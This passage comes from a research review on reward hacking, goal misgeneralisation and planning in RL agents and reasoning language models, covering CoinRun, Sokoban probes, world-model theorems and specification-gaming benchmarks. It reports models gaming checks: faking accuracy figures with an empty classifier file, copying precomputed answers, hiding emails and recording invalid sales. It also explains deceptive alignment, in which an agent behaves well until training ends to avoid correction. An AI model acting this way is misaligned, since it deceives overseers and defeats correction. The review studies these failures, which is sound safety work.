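Byrnes wrote his post in response to a position paper in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a planning agent he described as controllable and steerable. The agent would search for actions that keep its *intrinsic cost* low. A fixed module would compute this cost from the current state or a predicted one, with terms for things like pain, hunger, curiosity and the company of people. A trainable critic would estimate future costs.

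LeCun says little about how to build the terms that are supposed to make the agent kind, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People might label video frames by whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would then train a network on those labels, freeze it, and put it in the cost module.

This network would have to score situations very different from any that people had labelled, and the critic would have to predict those scores for plans very different from any the agent had tried. Both tasks are hard even when the new situations arise by chance, and the agent's search makes them harder because it favours plans that the network or the critic overrates. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent edits films of happy people until an odd texture makes the network's score extremely high.

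Byrnes adds to the earlier argument about learned rewards by identifying the critic as a second source of error. Even if the designers write a perfect cost module, the planner may choose a strange plan because the critic wrongly predicts that the module will assign it a low cost. The agent will discover the mistake only when it receives the actual cost.

A commenter on the post objected that LeCun's cost module would read the world model's internal state, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the network's errors less severe but didn't think it would eliminate them, and people would then have to label internal states that they can't easily interpret. He also considered penalising the agent for unfamiliar plans. He saw some promise in this, but the obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

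The objection shows that LeCun's proposal is missing an important part, but it may still be possible to supply it. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people have something like this architecture and are sometimes kind. He also mentions that researchers might get around both problems if they could interpret the trained critic and check directly which plans it favours.

### Agents that ran past the coin

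The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation used agents with no built-in planner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

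Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Even without this, the agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so they hadn't learned to ignore the coin completely. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agents scored almost the same with a visible coin as with an invisible one. In their version, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for agents to find it anywhere in a new level.

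The two teams produced similar failures in other settings.

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese (Langosco and colleagues) | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line (Langosco and colleagues) | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
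| Keys and Chests (Langosco and colleagues) | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it didn't need |
| Monster Gridworld (Shah and colleagues) | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |
| Coloured spheres (Shah and colleagues) | A partner visits the spheres in the right order | The partner visits them in a wrong order | Followed the partner |

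These cases aren't equally clear examples of a wrong goal. In the maze with the line, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, but "go to yellow things" is a reasonable goal to infer from its training. The choice is wrong only if the designers meant the agent to seek the line for its shape.

Keys and Chests is a better example, because only opening chests earned reward in either phase. While keys were scarce, collecting all of them was a good strategy. Once they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

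The coloured spheres example shows why competence can make a wrong goal more harmful. The agent gained reward for visiting spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting them in the wrong order. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but the trained agent skilfully followed its misleading partner and scored far below zero. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. Unlike in most of the examples, other researchers had built this agent for a different purpose.

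Langosco and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO, a model-free algorithm. Shah and colleagues used V-MPO, which is also model-free, for CoinRun and their gridworlds. They also found a case of goal misgeneralisation without any reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of requesting the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they then prompted it to evaluate 6 + 2, it output a question about the value of 6.

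An agent therefore doesn't need a built-in planner to misgeneralise its goal, and Shah and colleagues say that the failure can occur without search. (Some model-free agents learn to plan internally, as the next section discusses.) But none of these experiments used Dreamer, MuZero or another agent with an explicit world model, so they don't show whether planning makes the failure more or less common. They are also a poor guide to how common it is in general, because the researchers designed most of the tasks to produce it.

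### What planning might have changed

One of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds suggests that foresight could sometimes help. The agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. With none left, the chance of a new tree was only one in a million per step. The agent learned continuously, and as it became better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree. It then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

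Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation. Early on, the agent was so slow that the goals "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" led to the same behaviour. A planner with a sufficiently long horizon and an accurate model of regrowth could have told them apart before it felled the last tree, because the sustainable policy earned more reward under its reward function. But it would have had to learn about regrowth while the forest was still nearly full, and its world model might have been wrong about an empty one.

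Langosco and colleagues compared what the policy and the critic had learned in CoinRun agents, since PPO trains the two together. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value something closer to being next to the wall.

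A planner that scored its rollouts with this critic would probably have stopped at the wall, pursuing a different wrong goal and still missing the coin. A planner that also had a reward predictor might have done better. If the predictor had learned that touching the coin earns 10 points, the planner would have had a reason to collect the coin when a rollout passed through it. But it's hard to say whether the predictor would learn this from levels in which the coin and the wall always appear together.

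Researchers could test whether planning makes goal misgeneralisation more likely by training a MuZero-type agent and a PPO agent on the original CoinRun levels until they scored equally well, then moving the coin. They would vary only the amount of search and count separately how often each agent reached the coin, ran past it or got stuck. Hamrick and colleagues moved MuZero agents to unfamiliar mazes, but they measured how well the agents performed, not which goal they pursued, so their experiment doesn't answer this question.

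Such a test would also need to record what the reward predictor and the value function had learned. Otherwise, if a planner ran past the coin, researchers could not tell whether its reward predictor had predicted more reward at the wall, or whether its search had never reached the coin and its choice had depended on the value function.

### Choosing training levels by regret

The choice of training levels can matter a great deal even for agents that don't plan. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The researchers varied α, the share of training levels in which the cheese was somewhere else.

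Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels are unusual. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per unusual level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training finds only an approximately optimal policy, say one within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, training could end with the corner-seeking mouse. With ε = 0.01, for example, this could happen even if one level in a hundred had the cheese elsewhere. The same mouse could then fail in nearly every level after deployment, if the cheese is usually elsewhere.

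Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on *regret* instead, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a given level:

regret = best possible return − actual return.

An adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret unless the cheese is somewhere else, when it has a lot, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels. The bound is slightly weaker when the agent can't observe the whole level.

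In the experiments, the mouse reliably learned to go to the cheese under ordinary training only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. The most advanced one could create new levels by editing existing ones, and the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level. It remained robust even when only one training level in 100,000 had the cheese away from the corner.

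That method was given the best possible return, which designers will rarely know. When it had to estimate this return from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a version of Keys and Chests. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, which probably made its estimated regret on those levels too low.

All of these agents used PPO, so differences in planning can't explain the results. Changing how often a few levels appeared was enough to change which goal the agent learned. If researchers find that a planner misgeneralises more often than a model-free agent, they will need to check that both trained on the same levels. This check is especially important for agents like Dreamer, which train on imagined experience and may see a different mix of situations from the one their designers supplied.

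World models might also help here, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention them as one way to train agents in a very wide range of situations. The cleaning robot's designers could use one to generate rooms with the stain in every possible place, even if it was always in the corner of the real rooms. But if the reward predictor has already learned to favour the corner, it will reward the robot for going there in the generated rooms too. The theorem assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels, so the designers would need another way to score those rooms.

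### Good behaviour in training from an agent with another goal

In the cases so far, training could correct a wrong goal whenever that goal led to worse behaviour than the intended one. Training may not correct it if the agent's world model also covers its own training. Ngo and colleagues describe *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well mainly because this helps it achieve some other goal later. Behaving well earns high reward, which makes people more likely to trust and deploy the agent and makes training less likely to change its goal.

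They illustrate this with two agents that have the same wrong goal but plan over different periods. Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to reach the top-left corner, and the designers have added training rooms where the stain is somewhere else. Training will last ten more days, and then the robot will work in a house indefinitely. If it drives to the corner now, it achieves its goal for two days before training changes it. If it cleans the stain for ten days, it keeps its goal and can drive to the corner every day afterwards.

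Each day in the corner counts as 1, and later days are discounted as usual. With an effective horizon of five days, going to the corner at once is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth about 0.5, so the robot reveals its goal and training corrects it. With a horizon of 50 days, going at once is worth 1.98 and waiting is worth about 41, so the robot cleans the stain until training ends.

The second robot is like the current-reward agent that walks round the user to avoid a correction. It needs a goal that extends beyond training, a world model that predicts how training would change that goal, and some way to recognise when training is over. A robot that couldn't predict the correction would have no reason to wait until training ends. This is a real argument that planners are more prone to this kind of goal misgeneralisation, and not merely better at pursuing a wrong goal once they have one.

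But similar behaviour can arise without foresight. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped an unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Evolution could have produced this by eliminating the organisms that didn't stop, without any organism predicting anything.

Regret-based training might not remove a goal of this kind either. A robot that cleans every stain during training has little regret in any level it recognises as training, so the adversary has no high-regret levels to select. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and the robot could respond to something absent from those levels, such as a later date or the presence of a real family.

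It is very uncertain how likely any of this is. Shah and colleagues compare an agent that does its task as intended with a knowledgeable agent that has another goal and expects people to shut it down if it misbehaves. The two behave identically in training, even with a perfect reward, so the designers can't tell from that behaviour which one they have. But Shah and colleagues note that the learning algorithm will usually favour one of the two. They also tell a story about a programming system that hacks other computers to get people to approve its code. They consider the story quite implausible as written, though they know of no concrete technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

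Ngo and colleagues likewise present their argument as a conjecture about systems that don't yet exist. The most direct experiment they cite is by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to behave well when the date indicated training and badly when it indicated deployment. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment is evidence about whether training can remove it, but not about how often it would arise by itself.

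## Agents that plan without being built to

The agents that ran past the coin had no built-in planner, but they could still have been planning. A network trained only to repeat what earned reward might learn to look ahead if looking ahead earns more. If this is common, some of the "non-planners" in experiments are really planners, and we won't learn much about the effects of planning by comparing them with agents like MuZero.

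### Finding plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In the version they used, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a 2019 design with no explicit world model or search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers per square, and the agent updates this memory three times before every move. DRC agents behave rather like planners. They outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they do better with extra time before their first move. But many learned rules of thumb might together produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues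 examined the network itself.

"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The paper hypothesises that a Sokoban plan would contain two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact can be up, down, left, right or never.

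To look for these facts, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the agent's memory. A probe takes the 32 numbers for a square, computes a weighted sum for each of the five values, and picks the value with the highest sum. With only 160 weights, it can hardly work out a Sokoban solution by itself. In a blog post about the research, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush reports that the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's movements and above 0.86 for the boxes, where 1 is perfect. Probes that read the board instead of the agent's memory scored only 0.2 and 0.25.

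When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board, they saw connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the agent updated its memory. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box along a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way, and then switched to a longer route. Examples like this suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are selected examples, not a measurement.

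The memory might also predict the agent's moves without influencing them. To check, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the pattern the probe had learned for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. If the agent uses these patterns as its plan, it should now solve the level by the long route.

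| Route the researchers tried to change | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the three layers of the network, with 200 levels for each kind of route. Random patterns sometimes worked too, so merely disturbing the network can divert the agent. The probes' patterns worked much more often, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans those patterns represent.

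The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra memory updates. As it waited, the plans in its memory became better predictions of what it went on to do. Bush's post shows a level that the agent normally fails but solves after waiting three steps. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well.

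It's unclear how far this result generalises. A memory laid out like the board suits Sokoban unusually well, and most networks don't update their memory several times per move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and, more tentatively, in a Sokoban agent without a recurrent memory. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan. None of these experiments tested whether the agents hacked a flawed reward.

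### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must encode an accurate world model. This is a more general reason to expect simulators in agents that nobody designed to have them.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent fully observes the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of items in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at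 least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent.

Suppose one of the cleaning robot's squares is slippery, so that "up" works from there only 70 per cent of the time. We can recover this number from the robot's choices without looking inside it. We ask it to achieve either of these goals:

- Move left first, then try "up" from the slippery square ten times and have it work at most k times.
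- Move right first, then make the same ten attempts and have "up" work more than k times.

The robot can't change how often "up" works, so it should pick the goal with the better odds, and its first move shows which one it chose. For k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent, so the robot moves right. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it moves left. We raise k from zero until the robot switches, subtract a half from that k, and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10, or 0.65. With a hundred attempts, a perfect robot would switch at k = 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete transition model.

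An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late, because picking the wrong goal costs it little when the odds are nearly even. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

This bound is largest for p = 0.5:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
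| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Making the goals a hundred times as deep reduces the largest possible error by a factor of ten. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must encode a fairly good model if it keeps that up for very deep goals. The model can still be inaccurate for rare events. For p = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be nearly five times as large as p, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

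The procedure fails for an agent that is optimised only for what happens immediately after its first action. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need an estimate of how likely that is. If the robot moves up, that move may be far better than the alternatives, or all four moves may be equally good and the robot may have broken a tie. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to put a useful bound on the transition probabilities. The agent may still have a world model, but it can perform perfectly without one.

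The experiment tested the extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For the agents with the most training data, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at about 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked. However, the agents already had explicit world models and used them to plan, so the experiment doesn't test whether model-free agents acquire such models.

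Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their environment, provided that δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that agents must have world models if they perform well on average across a distribution of tasks.

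But real agents are unlikely to be good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose fixed choices depend only on its current state and goal can't keep δ below any fixed level short of 1 for all goals as their depth grows. They argue that we should instead ask which individual transitions an agent models accurately. The cleaning robot might model the floor very well but know nothing about the ceiling camera, and then its general competence wouldn't help it plan to cover the lens.

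### Having a model without planning

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Imagine a huge table that lists the right move for every goal and every history of events. If we questioned the table as we questioned the robot, we could recover the 70 per cent for the slippery square. But an agent that used the table would only look up its next move, without predicting or comparing anything. (Filling in the table might have taken a great deal of planning, of course.)

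Cifuentes's proof contains a similar case. When the agent can't fully observe its environment, one optimal policy for his test goals is to choose the first move carefully and then wander at random. There is no time limit, so wandering eventually brings the agent to the right place. It has to know which of two goals is more likely to succeed, but it does no planning after the first move.

Bush says that the Sokoban agent has no "true world model" because it doesn't explicitly approximate the environment's full dynamics. But it can predict enough about how it and the boxes will move to plan a solution.

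A world model can matter for safety even if the agent doesn't plan with it. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. An agent trained only on harmless goals could therefore already encode the information it would need to exploit a flawed reward. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent could use that information.

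### How much MuZero relied on search

Conversely, agents designed to plan may not depend much on planning when they act. In the 2020 MuZero experiment from the first section, the trained policy already had most of the benefit of search. Hamrick and colleagues also separately tested using search during training to improve the network's learning targets and to choose moves.

| Search for learning targets | Search for moves in training | Search for moves at test time | Median score |
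|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7 |
| Full | No | No | 68.5 |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Each of the two uses of search in training added 20 points or slightly more by itself, and together they added about 44. Even the weakest version planned a little, because it still used the learned model to look one step ahead in training. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many of the usual test environments don't require sophisticated reasoning, so the results may understate how much search helps on harder problems.

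They also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action, including those the trained policy rarely takes. Scores collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, the agent did much worse with this search than with its trained policy alone. The researchers think the value function was least accurate for actions the policy rarely took, and that the new search often picked actions whose value was overestimated.

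This is the selection effect from earlier sections, but here the error is in the value function instead of the reward or the world model. MuZero's usual search avoided much of the damage by staying close to what the policy would have done. Two planners that simulate the same number of futures can therefore differ greatly in how often they run into such errors.

### Choosing a fair comparison

One test of Parmar's claim would give a MuZero agent and a model-free agent the same flawed reward and compare how much each hacks it, but the model-free agent may also have learned to plan. Turning off MuZero's search doesn't remove the influence of planning, because planning helped train the policy that remains. If researchers weaken the model-free agent until it can't plan, any difference may just reflect its lower skill. Some newer systems don't fit either category. *An Introduction to World Models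 for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers systems that learn a world model and a policy jointly, and it treats language models as implicit world models.

It may be better to vary how much a single agent plans. Suppose researchers trained the Sokoban agent on a reward that gives a point whenever a box lands on a target, even if that box has landed there before. They could make the agent wait for different lengths of time before its first move, then count how often it solves the level and how often it pushes one box on and off a target for points. The trained network would be the same in every condition, and the probes could show whether the agent had planned the exploit in advance. Because extra thinking time makes the agent better at Sokoban generally, the researchers would need levels where exploiting the reward is about as hard as solving the level.

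Parmar contrasts agents that can simulate the consequences of their actions with agents that can't. If the theorem holds roughly for real environments, few agents in the second group can handle a wide range of long tasks. Choosing a model-free design then wouldn't remove the simulator, though it might make the simulator harder for designers to find. The agents most likely to lack one are narrow or short-sighted, like the robot with the lookup table, whose numbers apply to only one reward in one room.

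How far ahead an agent plans and how wide a range of goals it can achieve are therefore more useful questions than whether its designers gave it a world model. Planning depth affects whether the cleaning robot can find a ten-step exploit and whether it treats a distant reward as worth pursuing. The range of goals affects how much of the world the robot has to understand. A robot that only cleans floors may never learn what the ceiling camera does, but one that also changes light bulbs and repairs cameras probably will.

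## Evidence from language models that reason before acting

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers turn language models into agents by letting them run commands, edit files or play games, and now train many of these agents to write out their reasoning before acting. This reasoning often includes predictions about what the agent's actions would achieve, so researchers can also use it to test whether looking ahead leads to more reward hacking.

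### How written reasoning resembles planning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a classifier on it and report the classifier's accuracy. The model read the program that would check its submission and worked out that the program looked for three accuracy figures and a classifier file but never opened the file. It then made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty classifier file.

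R1-Zero had predicted how the checker would respond to a submission it hadn't yet made, which let the model cheat on that task without trial and error. The cleaning robot makes roughly the same kind of prediction when it simulates a route.

But a chain of reasoning is much less constrained than a tree search. MuZero compares more futures when given ten times as many simulations, while a language model that writes ten times as much may compare more futures, or may redo its arithmetic, reread the instructions or consider what the user would want. Some of these activities could lead it away from an exploit.

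A tree search also acts on its results automatically, whereas a reasoning model can predict that a plan will work and still turn it down. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, give an example from the word-guessing game Wordle. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a bug that would have revealed the secret word, and rejected it because using it would break the rules. (It then went looking for the place where the game stored the word.)

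A model's written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produces its action. The Sokoban agent in the previous section planned without writing anything, and a language model could do the same. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 28 per cent of the exploits came with no stated rationale, and even a stated rationale may be a poor guide to why the model acted. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore only a rough measure of how much it plans.

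### Eight tasks that a model can game

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want.

| Setting | What counts as gaming the task |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link to a rating form more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
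| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
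| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, reward action | Picking a harmful action that the prompt links to a high reward |

The settings differ in how much foresight they require. A customer-service model has to predict that an angry customer would leave a bad rating, but in the multiple-choice settings the prompt reveals which option scores well, so a model can game them without simulating much.

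Every leading model the researchers tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The revealed-score questions had one of the three highest average rates of gaming, along with the easy coding problems and the sales task, so rates can be high even when the exploit is easy to foresee.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

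Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. To measure the effect of this training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further, with reinforcement learning as part of that training.

| Before | After |
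|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT | OLMo-3-32B-Think |

The later model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. The average rate across the pairs rose in seven of the eight settings.

The rise averaged 301 per cent in the three coding settings, which include data entry, so the rate there roughly quadrupled. In the other five settings it averaged 43 per cent. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned similar exploits during training, much of which involved code, or may have generalised from harmless reasoning. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to the training environments.

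Some of the increase may come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. The researchers note that the earlier models sometimes could not reach the exploit because they had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry. The coding problems may have the same flaw, since a model has to pass the correct tests as well as the wrong one.

Suppose a model can reach an exploit in 20 per cent of its attempts and takes it in half of those. Its exploit rate is 10 per cent. If training lets it reach the exploit in 80 per cent of attempts, and it still takes it in half of those, the rate rises to 40 per cent. This 300 per cent increase comes entirely from the model being able to reach the exploit more often.

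This explanation is weaker for the multiple-choice questions, where any model can pick any answer. The 43 per cent rise outside coding is therefore probably a better guide to how training affects what models choose to do, although some of those settings also require skill.

A second problem is that three of the earlier models don't produce long reasoning and their successors do, so those pairs differ in both training and deliberation. But in the OLMo pair, both models reason before they answer, because the earlier one had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The rate rose by 32 per cent between the two OLMo models, the smallest increase of the four pairs. This comparison also left out data entry, because the OLMo models had no training in using tools.

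The best estimate here of the later training's effect when both models already reason is therefore 32 per cent. This could be too low, because the earlier model may have learned bad behaviour from the reasoning it imitated. It also includes the effect of training on preferred and rejected answers, which the developers combined with reinforcement learning.

Thaman found a much larger difference in exploit rates between two DeepSeek models on realistic office and programming tasks. V3 used exploits 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 per cent, although they completed similar shares of the tasks.

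| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Exploit rate (%) | Exploit rate on harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

General skill can't explain these figures by itself, because Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and had no recorded exploits on the standard versions. However, the completion rates can include tasks that a model completed by cheating. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, and the benchmark counted the task as both completed and exploited.

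The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or the examples may have taught V3 not to. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as suggestive.

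### Training small models on the old gridworlds

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by doing the training themselves. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. The models had to write down their thoughts before each move both before and after training, so the format stayed the same.

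In the Boat Race, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored about −24 on the visible reward and −23 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. After training, those scores rose to about 22 and 0. The model had learned to step back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps.

The gap between the two scores appeared only after training, which Çağatan and Zhao take as evidence that reinforcement learning produced it. But the untrained model played too poorly to exploit anything. Training also raised its hidden score by about 23 points, so the agent improved by the designers' standard even as the gap opened. The same happened in Absent Supervisor, the task with the forbidden short cut, where the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score rose from about −63 to 25 while its visible score reached 40.

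Looking ahead doesn't seem to have caused the failure in the Boat Race. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, earned about 24 points of visible reward by completing laps, slightly more than the trained models got from going back and forth. A planner that simulated both strategies would have had no strong reason to prefer going back and forth. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the trained models found a rewarding move almost immediately and never tried a full lap, so training couldn't reinforce completing laps.

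### More reasoning from the same model

A cleaner way to test deliberation is to keep the model fixed and change how much it reasons. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For three, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000 (a token is a word or part of one). For the other three, the researchers used the developers' own settings.

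All six models gamed their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort. The error bars overlapped for three of the six, so the evidence for those models is weak taken individually. But if effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six would show an increase by chance only about one time in 64. Models from the same company may not be independent. The effect was strongest in the OpenAI models.

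The effect of reasoning also varied a lot around these averages. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. In the sales task, more reasoning made the Claude models less likely to record an invalid sale but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to. All of them could use the extra reasoning to predict that the sale would meet the quota, so the difference probably comes from what their training had taught them to do with that prediction.

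The researchers also ran the two Claude models with no reasoning. One model's rate of gaming was highest in this condition, and the other's was joint highest. If deliberation were the main cause of gaming, these rates should have been the lowest.

One explanation is that some exploits are habits. A model without reasoning may make up a missing answer because that is the kind of text it has learned to produce, while a little reasoning gives it a chance to notice the problem. With a lot of reasoning, it may also find exploits it would otherwise miss, or reason its way to the conclusion that they are acceptable. The exploit rate would then be high with no reasoning, lower with a little, and higher again with a lot. The data fit this explanation, but two models are too few to establish it.

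Turning off a model's reasoning may not fully remove it. Some models use a single network with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in the non-thinking mode made behaviour from the thinking mode appear there too. A model with its reasoning switched off may therefore still deliberate a little. It also keeps the habits it learned from training with reasoning on, much as MuZero keeps what it learned from training with search when search is switched off at test time.

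The gridworlds include a counterexample to the upward trend. When Çağatan and Zhao raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort in the Boat Race from medium to high, its hidden score improved from 12.7 to 21.2. At medium effort, the model often got stuck moving back and forth, which earned only 9.4 points of visible reward. It would have scored better on both measures by doing laps, so this was closer to incompetence than to reward hacking.

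Comparing the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B also gives mixed results. The reasoning version did far better in the Boat Race. But in Tomato Watering, the task with the misleading bucket, it scored 4 points more on the visible reward than on the hidden one, while the non-reasoning version had no gap. The two versions also had different training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

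The prompts in these tests explained neither the goal nor the reward, so some of the models' behaviour was probably guesswork. For instance, in an environment that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, the reasoning version of Qwen3 got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the switch-off tile for something to collect. A model can therefore show a low rate of bad behaviour simply because it misunderstood the task.

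### Finding the exploit first

A language model can't foresee the benefit of reading an answer file it doesn't know exists. Roth and colleagues tested how agents come across such opportunities by adding files to ordinary text games. Some contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game, and a program recorded whenever an agent used them.

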